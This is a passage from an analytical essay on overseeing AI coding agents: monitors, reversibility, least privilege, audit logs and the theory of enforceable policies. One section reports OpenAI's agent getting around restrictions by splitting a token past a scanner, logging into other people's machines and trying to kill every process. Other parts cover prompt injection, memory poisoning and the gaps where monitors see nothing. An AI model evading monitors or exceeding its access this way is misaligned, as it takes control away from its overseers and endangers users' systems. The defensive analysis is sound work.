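A written rule can forbid sending data after reading a secret, but a rule that decides whether an action serves the user's request is much harder to write. Some developers therefore use a trained model as the monitor. *StepGuard* (2026) gives its model the user's request, the available tools, the earlier actions and results, and the agent's proposed action. The model judges whether the action is safe and, separately, whether the context contains a source of risk. The two judgments can differ because an agent can read a hidden instruction, ignore it and act safely. *DreamGuard* (2026) combines evidence of risk from several steps and tries to hold or block the first action that would cause harm.

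Rules are fast, people can read them, and they give the same answer every time. Xiao and colleagues report that ContrAgent was competitive with model-based judges on four benchmarks and took far less time per call. But a rule covers only the cases its author thought of. A model may recognise a problem that nobody anticipated, though it can also be wrong or be manipulated by a prompt injection. *DriftNet* (2026) cites a benchmark on which even frontier models had an F1 score of only 76.7 per cent, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms.

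Bosch acknowledges that using one fallible model to watch another moves the problem instead of solving it. He recommends mechanical checks wherever possible, such as comparing the actions an agent reported with those it took. In the refund example, this comparison would find the two extra refunds without relying on a model's judgment.

### OpenAI's trajectory monitor

*AgentTrust* (2026) reports that most guardrails in commercial use evaluate one call at a time. This step-level monitoring takes little compute because the monitor reads very little. A trajectory-level monitor must read far more, since the trace of an ordinary coding session can exceed 100,000 tokens (pieces of text roughly the size of a short word). Rereading it all at every step is slow and takes a lot of compute, so AgentTrust stores earlier results and has its model read only what changed.

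OpenAI adopted trajectory-level monitoring after a model built to work alone for long periods got around restrictions during internal use. In one case, the model split a token to get past the scanner. The company paused access to the model and built a system that checks the trace, as it grows, for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. If the system finds one, it can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews the work and can let the model continue if the alarm was false.

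To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of internal tasks in which the model had previously misbehaved. It reports that they caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and that it judged all the missed ones to be of low severity. It gives three examples:

- The model needed a command-line tool and opened a second coding agent with a flag called `--yolo`, although the job did not require the flag.
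- After noticing that a resource had disappeared, the model logged in to other machines belonging to the user it was working for. It also tried, without success, to log in to machines belonging to other OpenAI employees.
- When its commands froze, the model issued one that would have killed every process it had permission to kill on that machine. The command timed out before it ran.

The second and third examples caused little harm partly because the attempts failed. The same behaviour could have been serious with broader access or a command that did not time out. A monitor ought to stop dangerous attempts even if something else would have stopped them too.

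The test has other limits. OpenAI chose the tasks from failures it already knew about, built the safeguards and rated the severity of the misses. It does not report the number of tasks, the detection rate or the false alarm rate. It had also trained the model to behave better, so the improvement may not come only from the monitor. OpenAI notes that a replay won't always produce the same misbehaviour, because the model's choices are partly random and the reconstructed environment is imperfect.

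OpenAI restored limited access and said in July that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since. That is mildly encouraging, but OpenAI might not have seen circumventions that the monitor missed. OpenAI also said that the first version was deliberately conservative and that it was still reducing unnecessary interruptions.

The monitor sends its alerts to the user, which makes sense when the agent goes beyond what the user wanted. The alerts would help less in the Australian Signals Directorate's example of an insider who asks an agent to delete firewall logs, because the insider would tell the agent to continue.

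### What the trace leaves out

A monitor can only judge what reaches it, and recording everything is harder than it sounds. *Bistable by Construction* (2026) gives a small example from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which sends different notifications for successful and failed tool calls. A logger that listens only for the success notifications never records a failed command, so an overseer relying on it would not see an agent trying and failing to log in to ten machines.

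Shah and Kathrotia, who work at Google, argue that even a complete list of tool calls omits much of what determines an agent's behaviour. The harness also moves information into and out of the model's context, the text it can currently read. When the context fills up, the harness often replaces older parts with a summary. In one set of tests they cite, these summaries kept on average only 17 per cent of the user's constraints. A summary could drop an engineer's instruction to the coding agent not to publish anything. The trace would then show a permitted command to publish, but not that the agent had lost the instruction, unless somebody had recorded what the summary dropped.

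Memory creates a similar gap between sessions. Shah and Kathrotia describe a web agent that read one manipulated product page, saved its hidden instructions to memory and later followed them on other websites. A monitor that started with the later session would record the harmful action but not its source. Cancelled work can also affect later decisions. In another study they cite, a model server kept data from a cancelled line of work, and that data changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases even though the text was no longer in the request.

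Shah and Kathrotia propose recording each of these transfers and tested the idea on 240 runs, half of them with deliberate faults. A log of tool calls alone detected 16.7 per cent of the faults, and their full records detected 98.3 per cent, with no false alarms in either case. The test favours their design because they chose faults that occur in the transfers their system records, such as dropped constraints and reused approvals. Still, the result for tool-call logs shows that a monitor can receive every tool call and miss most faults of this kind.

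Shah and Kathrotia acknowledge that even with more recording, an attacker could steer an agent towards a channel that nobody logs, or flood the log with events.

### The three variants under a monitor

A monitor can catch variant A if it sees both the credential and the outgoing request and can hold the request before it is sent. The small automaton would be enough in the simple case. If the agent encodes the credential or hides both steps in a script, the company needs better labels, monitoring at the operating-system level, or a model that can recognise what the script does.

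In variant C, a trajectory-level monitor could compare the request for a date fix with the trace and flag the command that publishes the release. It might flag the problem earlier, when the agent raises the version number or builds the package, but those steps can also be part of a normal fix. Holding every release for approval is simpler and doesn't require the monitor to interpret the task, but a person then has to approve even the releases that someone requested.

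In Variant B, a monitor can learn little from the agent's steps, because they are the same ones it would take for a good fix. The monitor could examine the content of the edit, but that would be code review, done before the patch was finished. The trace may become more useful once someone has found the flaw. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of faulty security repairs that had passed functional tests, in which the mistake rarely began at the edit. When the trace kept only the final file, the study's judges disagreed most about where the mistake began. A record of the earlier steps could therefore help the company find out how the weakened signature check got into the patch.

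## The case for combining the two and limiting what the agent may do

A gate can stop the weakened signature check in variant B, and a monitor can stop the copied credential in variant A, so a company that wants both protections needs both checks. Checking everything twice would be slow and expensive, so supporters of a combined approach choose the control according to the harm. If nobody can reverse an action, the company holds it until it passes a check. If the company can reverse it, the agent goes ahead under a monitor and the company repairs any damage. If neither a reviewer nor a monitor could tell good use of a permission from bad, the agent doesn't get that permission.

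Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, argue that the harder an action is to repair, the more evidence and independent review it deserves beforehand. Approving a payment after it has gone through, for example, is too late. But they don't want approvals at every step, because people get tired of them and start agreeing without looking.

### When an action is reversible

People can easily mistake an irreversible action for a reversible one. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have a full record of the earlier state, the person or agent who acted must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. The coding agent's edits to its private copy of the library meet all three conditions. The copied credential fails the third, as does a published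 release once a customer has installed it.

Even a successful restoration can do harm. In experiments, restoring a saved copy of a file erased changes someone else had made since. Deleting a table that an agent had added to a database made the database look exactly as it had at the start, but it also deleted a row another user had put in that table.

Waghmare and Sufi gave draft ratings, on a five-level scale, to 536 tools that agents can call. They put 62.1 per cent in the lowest level, for calls that only read, and 21.5 per cent in the highest, which includes anything sent to outsiders. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the tools, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions in batches, only 75 of the new ratings matched the old ones, and most of the others were stricter. Some of the disagreement was about whether to count side effects such as notifications. Two companies could therefore easily rate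 the same tools differently.

### The three variants in a decision table

| Variant | Can the company reverse the harm? | Is it visible in the artefact? | Is it visible in the trace? | Suitable control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: copied credential | No. It can cancel the credential but can't get the copy back | No | Yes, if the monitor sees both the credential and the request | Keep the credential away from the agent, or block the request before it leaves |
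| B: weakened signature check | Yes before the merge, only partly once customers have installed it | Yes, though the reviewer may need to read code outside the patch | Hardly, since the steps look like those of a good fix | Hold the patch for review |
| C: unrequested release | Partly. It can withdraw the package, but some customers may already have it | No, the package may be clean | Yes, if the monitor compares the steps with the request | Remove the release token, or hold every release for approval |

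Holding an irreversible action doesn't always mean reviewing an artefact. In variant A, the company has to hold the network request.

The table is also easier to fill in with hindsight. In advance, a company doesn't know which variant it will face, so it has to sort types of action, such as editing a file, opening a connection or publishing a package. Many harmless actions will share a type with dangerous ones. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 harmless recorded runs through their system, which would have required approval 1,904 times, slightly more than a simple rule that treats reading and writing differently. Their system covered all 29 attacks they could trace to a particular action, compared with 18 for the simple rule. But all 11 extra cases came from treating web browsing as a possible leak.

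### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions it needs for its current task. It works even if every later check fails, because the agent can't misuse an access token it doesn't have.

Working out what a task needs is harder. *GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that stores a user's keys on the user's device and retrieves only those for the service in the request. An agent that sends a lunch invitation gets access to the email account but not the bank account. The system identifies the service by looking for its name in the request, which is crude, since a request like "fix the date bug" names no service. A trained model could handle more kinds of request, but Patil and colleagues think a list that people prepare in advance gives stronger security. They leave open how to combine the two approaches.

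Permissions can limit how an agent uses a tool as well as which tools it has. In an industrial example from *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025), one tool can only read measurements and another can only run simulations. A third, which controls real equipment, accepts only settings that are reversible and within fixed limits. Shi and DiFranzo add that permissions should account for the people an agent's actions affect. For example, access to a shared calendar doesn't give an agent the authority to cancel a colleague's meeting.

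If the coding agent could upload encrypted archives to an outside storage service, a reviewer couldn't read the archives and a monitor would see only permitted uploads. Neither could tell a backup from a theft, so the company should remove the permission and have a separate process make the backups.

This has a cost. An agent with no credentials would be safe, as Patil and colleagues point out, but it wouldn't be much use.

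### Staged release

When a permission is too useful to remove but too dangerous to leave unchecked, the company can let the agent request the action and delay its effect. *Cordon* (2026) applies this idea to an agent's whole session, which it treats as a transaction, the database term for a group of changes that are accepted or cancelled together. Changes to local files can be rolled back. Messages, network requests and other external effects wait for a decision to release them, which takes into account whether the agent had the authority and where the content came from. GitHub's staged outputs, described earlier, work similarly for pull requests and comments.

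If the agent needs a package from the internet to run the tests, holding the download until the end would stop the work. So the company has to let some requests through as they come, and the monitor has to check those.

Software companies also use "staged release" to mean sending a new version to a few customers first. In the payment example, this would limit how many customers received a bad version, but it wouldn't protect the first few. It also works only if someone notices the fault, and a weakened signature check could go unnoticed for months.

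### Undo and damage confinement

Undo and compensation are older ideas from databases. Patil and colleagues present GoEX, released in April 2024, as a first step towards a system that applies them to the actions of language models. At the time, people usually checked a model's code or commands before running them. Patil and colleagues argue that it is often easier to let the agent act and then check the result, provided the user can undo the action or has limited the possible damage beforehand. They concede that for an audit report it may be better to check the process.

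GoEX offers two ways to undo a database change. It can keep a transaction open until the user accepts the change or rolls it back. This is dependable, but other users may have to wait. Alternatively, it can have a model write a second command to reverse the first, then test the pair on a small mock database. This scales better but depends on the model getting the reversal right. GoEX handles files in much the same way, using Git to keep the old versions.

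Actions on outside services are harder to reverse. GoEX keeps a table of actions and their reversals, and asks the model to write any missing reversals. The system then records whether each reversal worked, so the model should get each one wrong at most once. But even one error can be serious, since a command to delete a Slack message may also specify how many messages to delete, and a careless reversal could remove a whole conversation. Even a correct deletion wouldn't meet Waghmare and Sufi's conditions, because the recipients may have already read the message.

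If an action can't be undone, Patil and colleagues fall back on damage confinement, which means deciding in advance how much harm the user can accept. They suggest that a user might risk a pizza going to the wrong address but keep the agent away from the bank. In practice, this again means restricting the agent's access.

Later work has mostly tried to make reversal more dependable. *NaSh* (2025) proposes that services provide an undo command for each call and return its conditions, such as a deadline. If one service calls another, the earliest deadline applies to the whole chain. *POLAR* (2026) describes two systems that borrow from database research. SagaLLM prepares a compensating action for each step when it plans the work, and runs those actions in reverse order after a failure. STRATUS keeps a list of completed actions that a separate undo agent can reverse.

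A compensating action makes up for an effect without necessarily erasing it, as a refund does for a mistaken charge. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) asks for explicit authorisation before any action that nobody can compensate for. It acknowledges that current systems fall furthest short of its design on rollback. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of the 435 works it examined offered any way to roll back. For now, a company shouldn't classify an action as reversible until it has tried reversing it.

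### Runtime assurance

Safety engineers have long combined a system they can't fully verify with a simpler one they can. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a case from May 2016. A student pilot lost consciousness in a tight turn, and his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A collision-avoidance system detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, levelled the wings and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

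The pilot was the primary controller here, but the same design works if the primary controller is a neural network. The primary controller proposes an input, such as a movement of the controls. A monitor checks the input against the state of the aircraft and passes it on if it is safe. Otherwise, the monitor changes the input or hands control to a simple backup. In the version called the Simplex architecture, engineers verify the monitor and the backup, so they don't need to prove anything about the primary controller.

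The monitor has to act while the backup can still help. Hobbs and colleagues express each safety requirement as a function φ of the state x, with φ(x) ≥ 0 whenever the requirement holds. For two aircraft that must stay 30 metres apart, φ is the distance between them in metres minus 30. A system can meet every requirement now and still be unable to avoid violating one later. For example, a car travelling at 100 miles per hour two feet from a wall has not hit it yet, but braking can't prevent the crash. The safe set therefore contains only the states from which the system can go on meeting every requirement.

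An aircraft suits this method well. Its altitude and speed can be measured, the laws of motion predict where it will be in a few seconds, and levelling the wings and pulling up is a good response whatever the pilot was trying to do. An office agent has none of these advantages. No instrument measures whether a release serves the user's purpose, and no equations predict how colleagues and customers will react to an email. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) makes a similar distinction for cloud systems, where the danger is usually misunderstanding what a change means.

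The obvious fallback for an office agent is to stop. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* recommends a "safe halt", in which the agent stops acting and hands the problem to a person. This is often right, but it can leave work half finished. If the coding agent has cancelled an old payment key and not yet installed the new one, customers can't pay until somebody steps in. Stopping also doesn't undo messages the agent has already sent. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) calls it an open question how to adapt ideas like Simplex to language-model agents.

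The method can still help with narrow jobs. For example, the payment company could return automatically to the previous version of its library if the share of failed payments passed a limit. The company can measure that share, and it has already used the previous version. This would catch a date routine that broke payments, but probably not variant B, because a weak signature check makes fewer payments fail.

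### Evidence from before, during and after the work

A company also needs to find out what happened when its controls fail. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, set out five conditions for a reliable investigation. In variant C they would require the following:

- Action recoverability: the log has enough detail to reconstruct the command that published the package.
- Lifecycle coverage: it includes failed attempts, retries, approvals and work passed to other agents.
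- Policy checkability: an investigator can tell from the log whether the release broke a rule.
- Responsibility attribution: the log links the release to the user, the agent, any skill it used and the tool.
- Evidence integrity: nobody can change the log unnoticed.

An investigation can fail because the log omits one detail. If every release needs approval but the log doesn't record approvals, investigators can't tell from the log whether the agent broke that rule, however many other events it records.

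Nian and colleagues group the available tools as detect, enforce and recover, and test one of their own tools for each. They scanned six open-source agent projects to detect problems before deployment and found 617 security weaknesses, 269 of which they rated critical. This is indirect evidence, because a security weakness isn't the same as a gap in the records. They enforced rules during the work by checking each tool call before it ran. The checker blocked all 48 attacks in their collection and wrongly flagged 1.2 per cent of 500 harmless calls. It typically added 8.3 milliseconds, not counting any time spent waiting for a person.

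To recover evidence afterwards, they hid a statistical signal in each agent's text. It let them identify the author of 82 to 87 per cent of the text without ordinary logs. In a harder test that removed every agent identifier, the method scored only 21.5 to 24.5 per cent, too low to assign blame, though other methods scored at most 4.2 per cent.

They argue that no single moment can satisfy all five conditions. Before deployment, people can inspect code and settings but not what the agent will later do. A monitor can record actions as they happen, but only inside the system where it runs. Afterwards, investigators can collect records from several companies, but they can't recreate details nobody saved.

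I find the argument persuasive in outline, but it doesn't make the three moments equally important.

By the researchers' own assessment, controls during the work directly support four of the five conditions and partly support the fifth, responsibility attribution. They have not tried a complete investigation of a deployed system.

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about preventing harm. In its example, a carer asks a robot to visit three rooms. Checking the plan against the request and the rules can't reveal that one room is closed for a clinical procedure. Only a check of current conditions can do that, and a third check has to control the robot's movements.

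### What public sources describe

Shi and DiFranzo looked for these controls in 63 public sources on agents, including 46 research papers and only six pieces of technical documentation. They counted a checkpoint only if the source described a pause or review before a consequential action. Recovery had to repair an outside effect, so retrying a task didn't count.

| Feature | Clearly described | Partly described |
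|---|---|---|
| Access to tools | 40 | 15 |
| Monitoring or traces | 37 | 23 |
| Checkpoints | 6 | 40 |
| Independent validation | 4 | 36 |
| Recovery | 2 | 38 |

The sources often mentioned human review or rollback without explaining when the review happened or which effects people could undo. A customer would struggle to judge the controls from public sources like these. This doesn't show that deployed agents lack the controls, because one person did the coding, the sample wasn't representative, and researchers writing about tool use have little reason to describe a company's recovery plan.

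### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act combines checks before and after release for systems it classes as high-risk. Before selling one, a provider must complete a conformity assessment of whether the system meets the Act's requirements. The system must keep logs and allow human oversight while in use, and the provider must continue to monitor it after release.

An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the main requirements for high-risk AI systems in July 2026. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 in listed areas such as recruitment, credit and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. A system on the market by the relevant date generally falls under the rules only if its design later changes significantly.

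An agent that fixes bugs in a payment library would probably not count as high-risk, so its owners would have to choose most of these controls for themselves.

### Who is responsible for the whole

Adding checks costs money and can make people careless. The reviewers of the date fix may assume that the monitor will catch anything serious, while the team running the monitor assumes that the reviewers read every line. The two checks may also miss the same problems, as the reviewing models on SecPRBench did.

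Layers that check different things can't replace each other. Suppose each of Bensalem and colleagues' three layers works 95 per cent of the time. If we don't know how their failures are related, we can guarantee only that all three work at once at least 85 per cent of the time, because the three 5 per cent failure rates could add up.

Shi and DiFranzo warn that detailed logs can also take the place of real control. A company may be able to show exactly what its agent did even though nobody had the authority to stop it. Responsibility is also easily split between teams. For example, one team may require approval for payments while another builds an approval screen that appears only after the money has been sent.

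Bensalem and colleagues propose writing down what each layer assumes and what it guarantees, so that one layer's guarantee supplies the next one's assumption. In the payment example, the reviewers might assume that the agent had no access to live credentials, and someone would have to confirm this. This exposes gaps between teams but doesn't make anyone responsible for closing them. The company still needs a named person who can refuse a release, withdraw a permission and stop the agent, and who tests the whole process from the request to the repair.

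## What each kind of check can decide in principle

A company could fix some weaknesses in its checks by hiring more reviewers or buying a better monitor, but others would remain even with an unlimited budget, because no program can answer certain questions about what other programs will do. Computer scientists have worked out which policies people can enforce by examining a program before it runs and which they can enforce by monitoring it while it runs. Most of this work is older than language-model agents and concerns ordinary programs.

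### Rice's theorem

Suppose the payment company wants a tool that can read any patch and always correctly determine whether the code will ever send a credential to an outside server. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that nobody can build such a tool. His theorem applies to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack, but not to properties of a program's description. For example, a tool can easily check whether a description has at most 100 states (*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, 2026).

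The proof relies on the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Given any program M, we can write a new program that runs M cut off from the outside world and then sends the credential. The new program sends the credential exactly when M stops. A tool that could always tell whether such a program sends the credential would therefore solve the halting problem.

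*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives the example of a program that searches the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on for one that is not the sum of two primes, and takes a forbidden action if it finds one. According to Goldbach's conjecture, no such number exists. Searches up to 4 × 10¹⁸ have found no counterexample, but nobody has proved the conjecture, so no one can currently say whether the program is safe, even though it is short and easy to read.

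Seeing a program take a forbidden action proves that it is unsafe. A run without one doesn't prove that the program is safe, however long it lasts, because the next step might be forbidden.

A check that has to give an answer before the program runs therefore has three options:

- It can reject some good programs. The verifier for eBPF, a system for adding small programs to an operating system's kernel, admits only programs it can prove safe.
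- It can pass some bad programs. Test suites, pattern scanners and reviewing models all do this, and some of them reject good programs as well.
- It can restrict what people or agents may submit. For example, the company could accept only changes to a settings file with a fixed list of permitted values, or require a machine-checkable proof with every program.

Another restriction is to let a program run for only T steps. A checker can then run it in a sandbox for T steps and observe what it does. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can be much faster than this on every program. Someone can write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicted. If the checker finishes early, the program has enough steps left to do so.

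Real computers have finite memory, so in theory a tool could examine every state a program can reach. But a program with m bits of memory has 2^m possible states, which for most software is far too many to examine.

### What a monitor that can only stop a program can enforce

A monitor doesn't have to predict everything a program will do, since it can wait until a forbidden action is about to happen. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which policies this method can enforce if the monitor's only response is to stop the program. He showed that such a policy must meet three conditions:

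- Each run passes or fails by itself, without comparison with other runs.
- Once a run has broken the policy, nothing later can repair it. The monitor can't let a violation pass in the hope of a later repair, because the program might end first.
- Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps.

Policies that meet these conditions are called safety properties. Informally, a safety property requires that some specified bad thing never happens, which is narrower than the everyday meaning of "safety". The rule that the small automaton enforced earlier, against sending data outside after reading a secret, is a safety property. The earlier rule that every refund request must eventually get an answer is not, because however long a request has waited, it could still be answered later.

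In Schneider's online shopping example, a monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except deliver the service after a customer pays, but it can't make the seller deliver, because the seller can simply do nothing.

His result sets an upper limit, so a monitor may not be able to enforce every safety property. It also assumes that the program can't tamper with the monitor and that the monitor receives every relevant step.

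### Static checks, monitors and rewriting

Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider (2006), in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, compared monitors with two other methods. They model a program as a machine with three tapes:

- The input tape holds everything the program learns only as it runs, such as what users type and the results of random choices.
- The work tape is the program's private memory, which the enforcement mechanism cannot read directly.
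- The trace tape records the events that the mechanism can observe.

A static check reads the program and must accept or reject it in finite time. By definition, it can enforce exactly the decidable policies, those for which some algorithm always gives the right answer. For example, an algorithm can decide whether a program stops within 100 steps, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it eventually stops. A static check can still guarantee that every program it accepts eventually stops by accepting only those that stop within 100 steps, but it then rejects every program that stops later.

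Hamlen and colleagues also count a trial run as a static check, as long as it is certain to end with a yes-or-no answer. By their definition, a test suite with a time limit is static analysis even though the code runs.

In their model, a monitor can read the program's code, so it can run any static check as soon as the program loads. It can also enforce rules that no static check can decide, such as "never write to the disk's boot sector", by blocking the write when the program attempts it.

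Monitoring still isn't always the better choice. Hamlen and colleagues point out that a monitor slows the program down and may find a violation only after much of the work is done, and someone may then have to undo that work. Their comparison also assumes that both methods have the same information. A reviewer with the source code may be able to enforce policies that a monitor without it cannot.

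Earlier work had described the policies a monitor can enforce as those for which an algorithm can detect every violation in finite time, even if the algorithm runs forever on a compliant program. These policies are called co-recursively enumerable. Hamlen and colleagues showed that this class is too large, because a violation is sometimes detected too late to prevent it.

In their example, a service lends a resource to one program at a time and can't take it back. When a program signals that it has finished, the service lends the resource to another. If the first program then uses the resource again, the monitor detects this, but by then two programs have access. To prevent this, the monitor would have to determine, when the first program signals, whether that program will ever use the resource again, which no algorithm can do for every program.

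The third method is to rewrite the program before it runs. The new version must always obey the policy, and a program that already obeyed it must behave as it did before. Suppose administrators want programs to behave as if a certain secret file did not exist. A monitor can't enforce this, because it would have to compare what the program does with what the program would have done without the file. A rewriter can change the program so that its directory listings leave the file out, without having to determine whether the program would have reacted to it.

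Hamlen and colleagues conclude that a monitor can enforce the policies that are both co-recursively enumerable and enforceable by rewriting. The table shows how their classes of policies overlap.

| Policy | Static check | Monitor | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program stops within 100 steps | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The program never writes to the boot sector | No | Yes | Yes |
| The program behaves as if the secret file did not exist | No | No | Yes |
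| The program stops on at least one input | No | No | No |
| No program is acceptable | Yes | No | No |

The policy in the last row allows no behaviour at all, so only a static check can enforce it, by rejecting every program. A monitor or a rewriter has to leave some acceptable behaviour. Apart from this case, monitors can enforce every policy that static checks can, and rewriting can enforce every policy that monitors can. The results for rewriting depend on when two programs count as behaving the same.

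An agent's harness could use a method similar to rewriting. It could leave the credential file out of every listing and search result it returns to the coding agent, so that nobody would need to work out whether the agent would have misused the file.

### Monitors that can hold back or add actions

*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies "edit automata", monitors that can stop a program, suppress an action or insert one. Such a monitor can hold back a program's actions while the program carries on as if they had taken effect, then release them once the whole sequence is acceptable.

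This allows the monitor to enforce some policies that are not safety properties. One example is "a program that does anything must eventually perform an audit". The monitor holds every action until the audit and then releases them all. If the program never performs the audit, none of its actions take effect.

The method works for what Ligatti and colleagues call renewal properties. A run that goes on forever satisfies such a property exactly when it keeps returning to points where everything so far is acceptable. "Every file the program opens must eventually be closed" is not a renewal property if there are several files. The program could close each file eventually but always open another before closing the last one, so it would never reach a point where all the files were closed.

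GitHub's staged outputs and Cordon's transactions hold back actions in much the same way. Like edit automata, they have trouble when a program needs a reply from outside. In an example from Ligatti and colleagues, a monitor can't get a reply to an email without sending it, and can't unsend the email after seeing the reply.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies this to AI agents whose actions are irreversible. Its example is the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow each payment. An edit automaton could hold the payment until the confirmation arrives. A monitor that must immediately allow or block each tool call can't enforce the rule. If it allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and if it blocks the payment, it may stop an agent that would have confirmed it.

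### Actions a monitor can observe but not prevent

Schneider noticed that a monitor can't enforce the rule "nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource", even though it is a safety property, because time keeps passing after the monitor stops the program. A monitor can enforce the limit if it is counted in the program's own steps, since stopping the program also stops the count.

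*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) builds a more exact theory from this observation. It divides actions into controllable ones, which a monitor can prevent, and only-observable ones, which the monitor can see but not prevent. Clock ticks, which occur once per unit of time, are only observable.

The first policy forbids any login for at least 3 time units after a failure. The monitor can only observe failures and ticks, but it can control logins. If the program attempts a login after a failure and two ticks, the monitor refuses it. In Basin and colleagues' version, a login is still too early after the third tick, so the monitor allows logins again after the fourth. The monitor can enforce this policy because only a login can break it, and it can prevent every login.

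The second policy requires a delivery within 3 time units of each request, unless the system stops in the meantime. Suppose the trace is a request followed by three ticks. The policy still holds, because the delivery could come before the next tick. If the fourth tick comes first, the policy is broken, and the monitor could not have prevented that tick. It could have shut the system down after the third tick, but that would also have stopped systems that were about to deliver on time, and a monitor that enforces a policy properly must leave compliant runs alone.

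Basin and colleagues prove that a monitor of this kind can enforce a policy exactly when three conditions hold. Every violation must be traceable to a controllable action, a computer must be able to decide whether a partial trace could still belong to a compliant run, and a system that has done nothing yet must count as compliant. For a policy written as a finite automaton, a program can check whether it is enforceable and, if so, build the monitor.

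A monitor that could make the delivery itself would be in a better position. For example, a company could require an answer to every customer within an hour and have a separate process send a standard reply after 50 minutes. This works only if a standard reply counts as an answer and the process can always send it.

### Why one trace can't show a leak

Suppose the coding agent can read a secret key and publishes the library's next version as 2.1.4 if the key's first digit is even and as 2.1.5 if it is odd. An outsider who knows the scheme can tell from the version number whether the digit is even or odd. But the trace shows only that the agent published version 2.1.4, which looks normal. To detect the leak, an overseer would have to know what the agent would have published with a different key.

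Rules about information flow concern the whole set of a program's possible runs, and are called hyperproperties. Schneider showed that a monitor that judges one run at a time can't exactly enforce the policy "no information flows from x to y". Stopping some runs can even create a leak. If a program's outputs are unrelated to a secret, but a monitor blocks certain combinations of secret and output, the remaining outputs may reveal something about the secret.

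Hamlen and colleagues explain why a monitor can fail if it runs two copies of the program with different secrets and compares them. The copies may behave equivalently without doing so step by step, so the monitor might have to wait for an unlimited time before it could compare them. In Pérez-Acle's model, some leaks also can't be confirmed by any finite amount of evidence. When one copy has published something that the other hasn't, there is no general way to tell whether the slower copy has stopped or will catch up.

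In practice, people enforce a stricter rule that implies the one they want, such as "send nothing outside after reading a secret". This rule prevents this kind of leak, provided the monitor recognises every transmission, but it also blocks the harmless package download described earlier. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) applies the same limit to AI agents, whose guardrails check one run at a time and so can't enforce rules that depend on comparing runs.

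### Applying the results to agents

Applying the older theorems to agents takes some interpretation. In Hamlen and colleagues' model, an agent's input tape would hold the web pages it reads, the results its tools return and the random draws that select each piece of text. A check before the run would have to cover every possible combination of these inputs, while a monitor has to handle only those that occur. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) extends Rice's theorem to agents that interact with their surroundings and depend on outside randomness.

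A language model by itself is more limited than an agent that can write files and run programs, because the model does a bounded calculation for each piece of text and the agent doesn't have this bound. Verifying even simple properties of neural networks can still be very hard.

Checking an artefact avoids part of the problem, because once the coding agent has submitted its patch, the random draws and web pages that led to it no longer matter to the reviewer. But the patch is a program, and it will receive payment instructions that nobody has written yet, so Rice's theorem applies to it too. A draft email is easier to check because the text doesn't go on to do anything. A scanner can decide with certainty whether it contains any of the company's current keys in plain form, but it can't decide so easily whether the email reveals a secret in other words.

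Monitors have a different weakness, which is that they can't enforce a rule about an event that never reaches the trace they depend on. Hamlen and colleagues distinguish this from lacking the computing power to enforce a policy, a problem that a better algorithm may help with. Schneider warned that a rule against sending messages has to cover every way of sending them, including those deep in the system. The small automaton had the same labelling problem.

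All these theorems also assume a formal policy, and "do what the user wanted" isn't one. Even narrower policies take a lot of work to write. The benchmark policy in *Tether* (2026), a system that enforces formal rules on agents, has 24 rules and many lists of exceptions, and the paper describes writing such policies as tedious and error-prone. *Tether* can have a language model search for a machine-checked proof that the rules guarantee a stated condition. This catches mistakes in the rules, but someone still has to state the right condition.

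Some rules also contain a question that no exact procedure can answer. Ray proves that a monitor deciding before each tool call can enforce exactly the satisfiable safety properties that its memory can track, provided it gets a correct answer to every question the policy raises. A daily limit on transfers to each recipient is easy to track with counters. But "Never email personal information to an unapproved recipient" requires judging whether the text contains personal information, and that judgement can be wrong. The theorem then guarantees only that the monitor acts correctly on the answers it receives.

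A fixed rule may also be unable to stop attacks that manipulate an agent's context without blocking legitimate requests. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian for this argument.

### Worst cases and typical cases

An impossibility theorem shows that a check must fail on at least one program, but not how often it will fail on the programs a company receives.

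Pérez-Acle tested this with 2.2 million random programs for a simple simulated machine. About 1.6 per cent of them were unsafe, and most of those took the forbidden action within a few steps. A trial run of 8 steps missed 30.2 per cent of the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, the longest tested. A run of 64 steps missed two unsafe programs across all lengths, and runs of 128 steps or more missed none.

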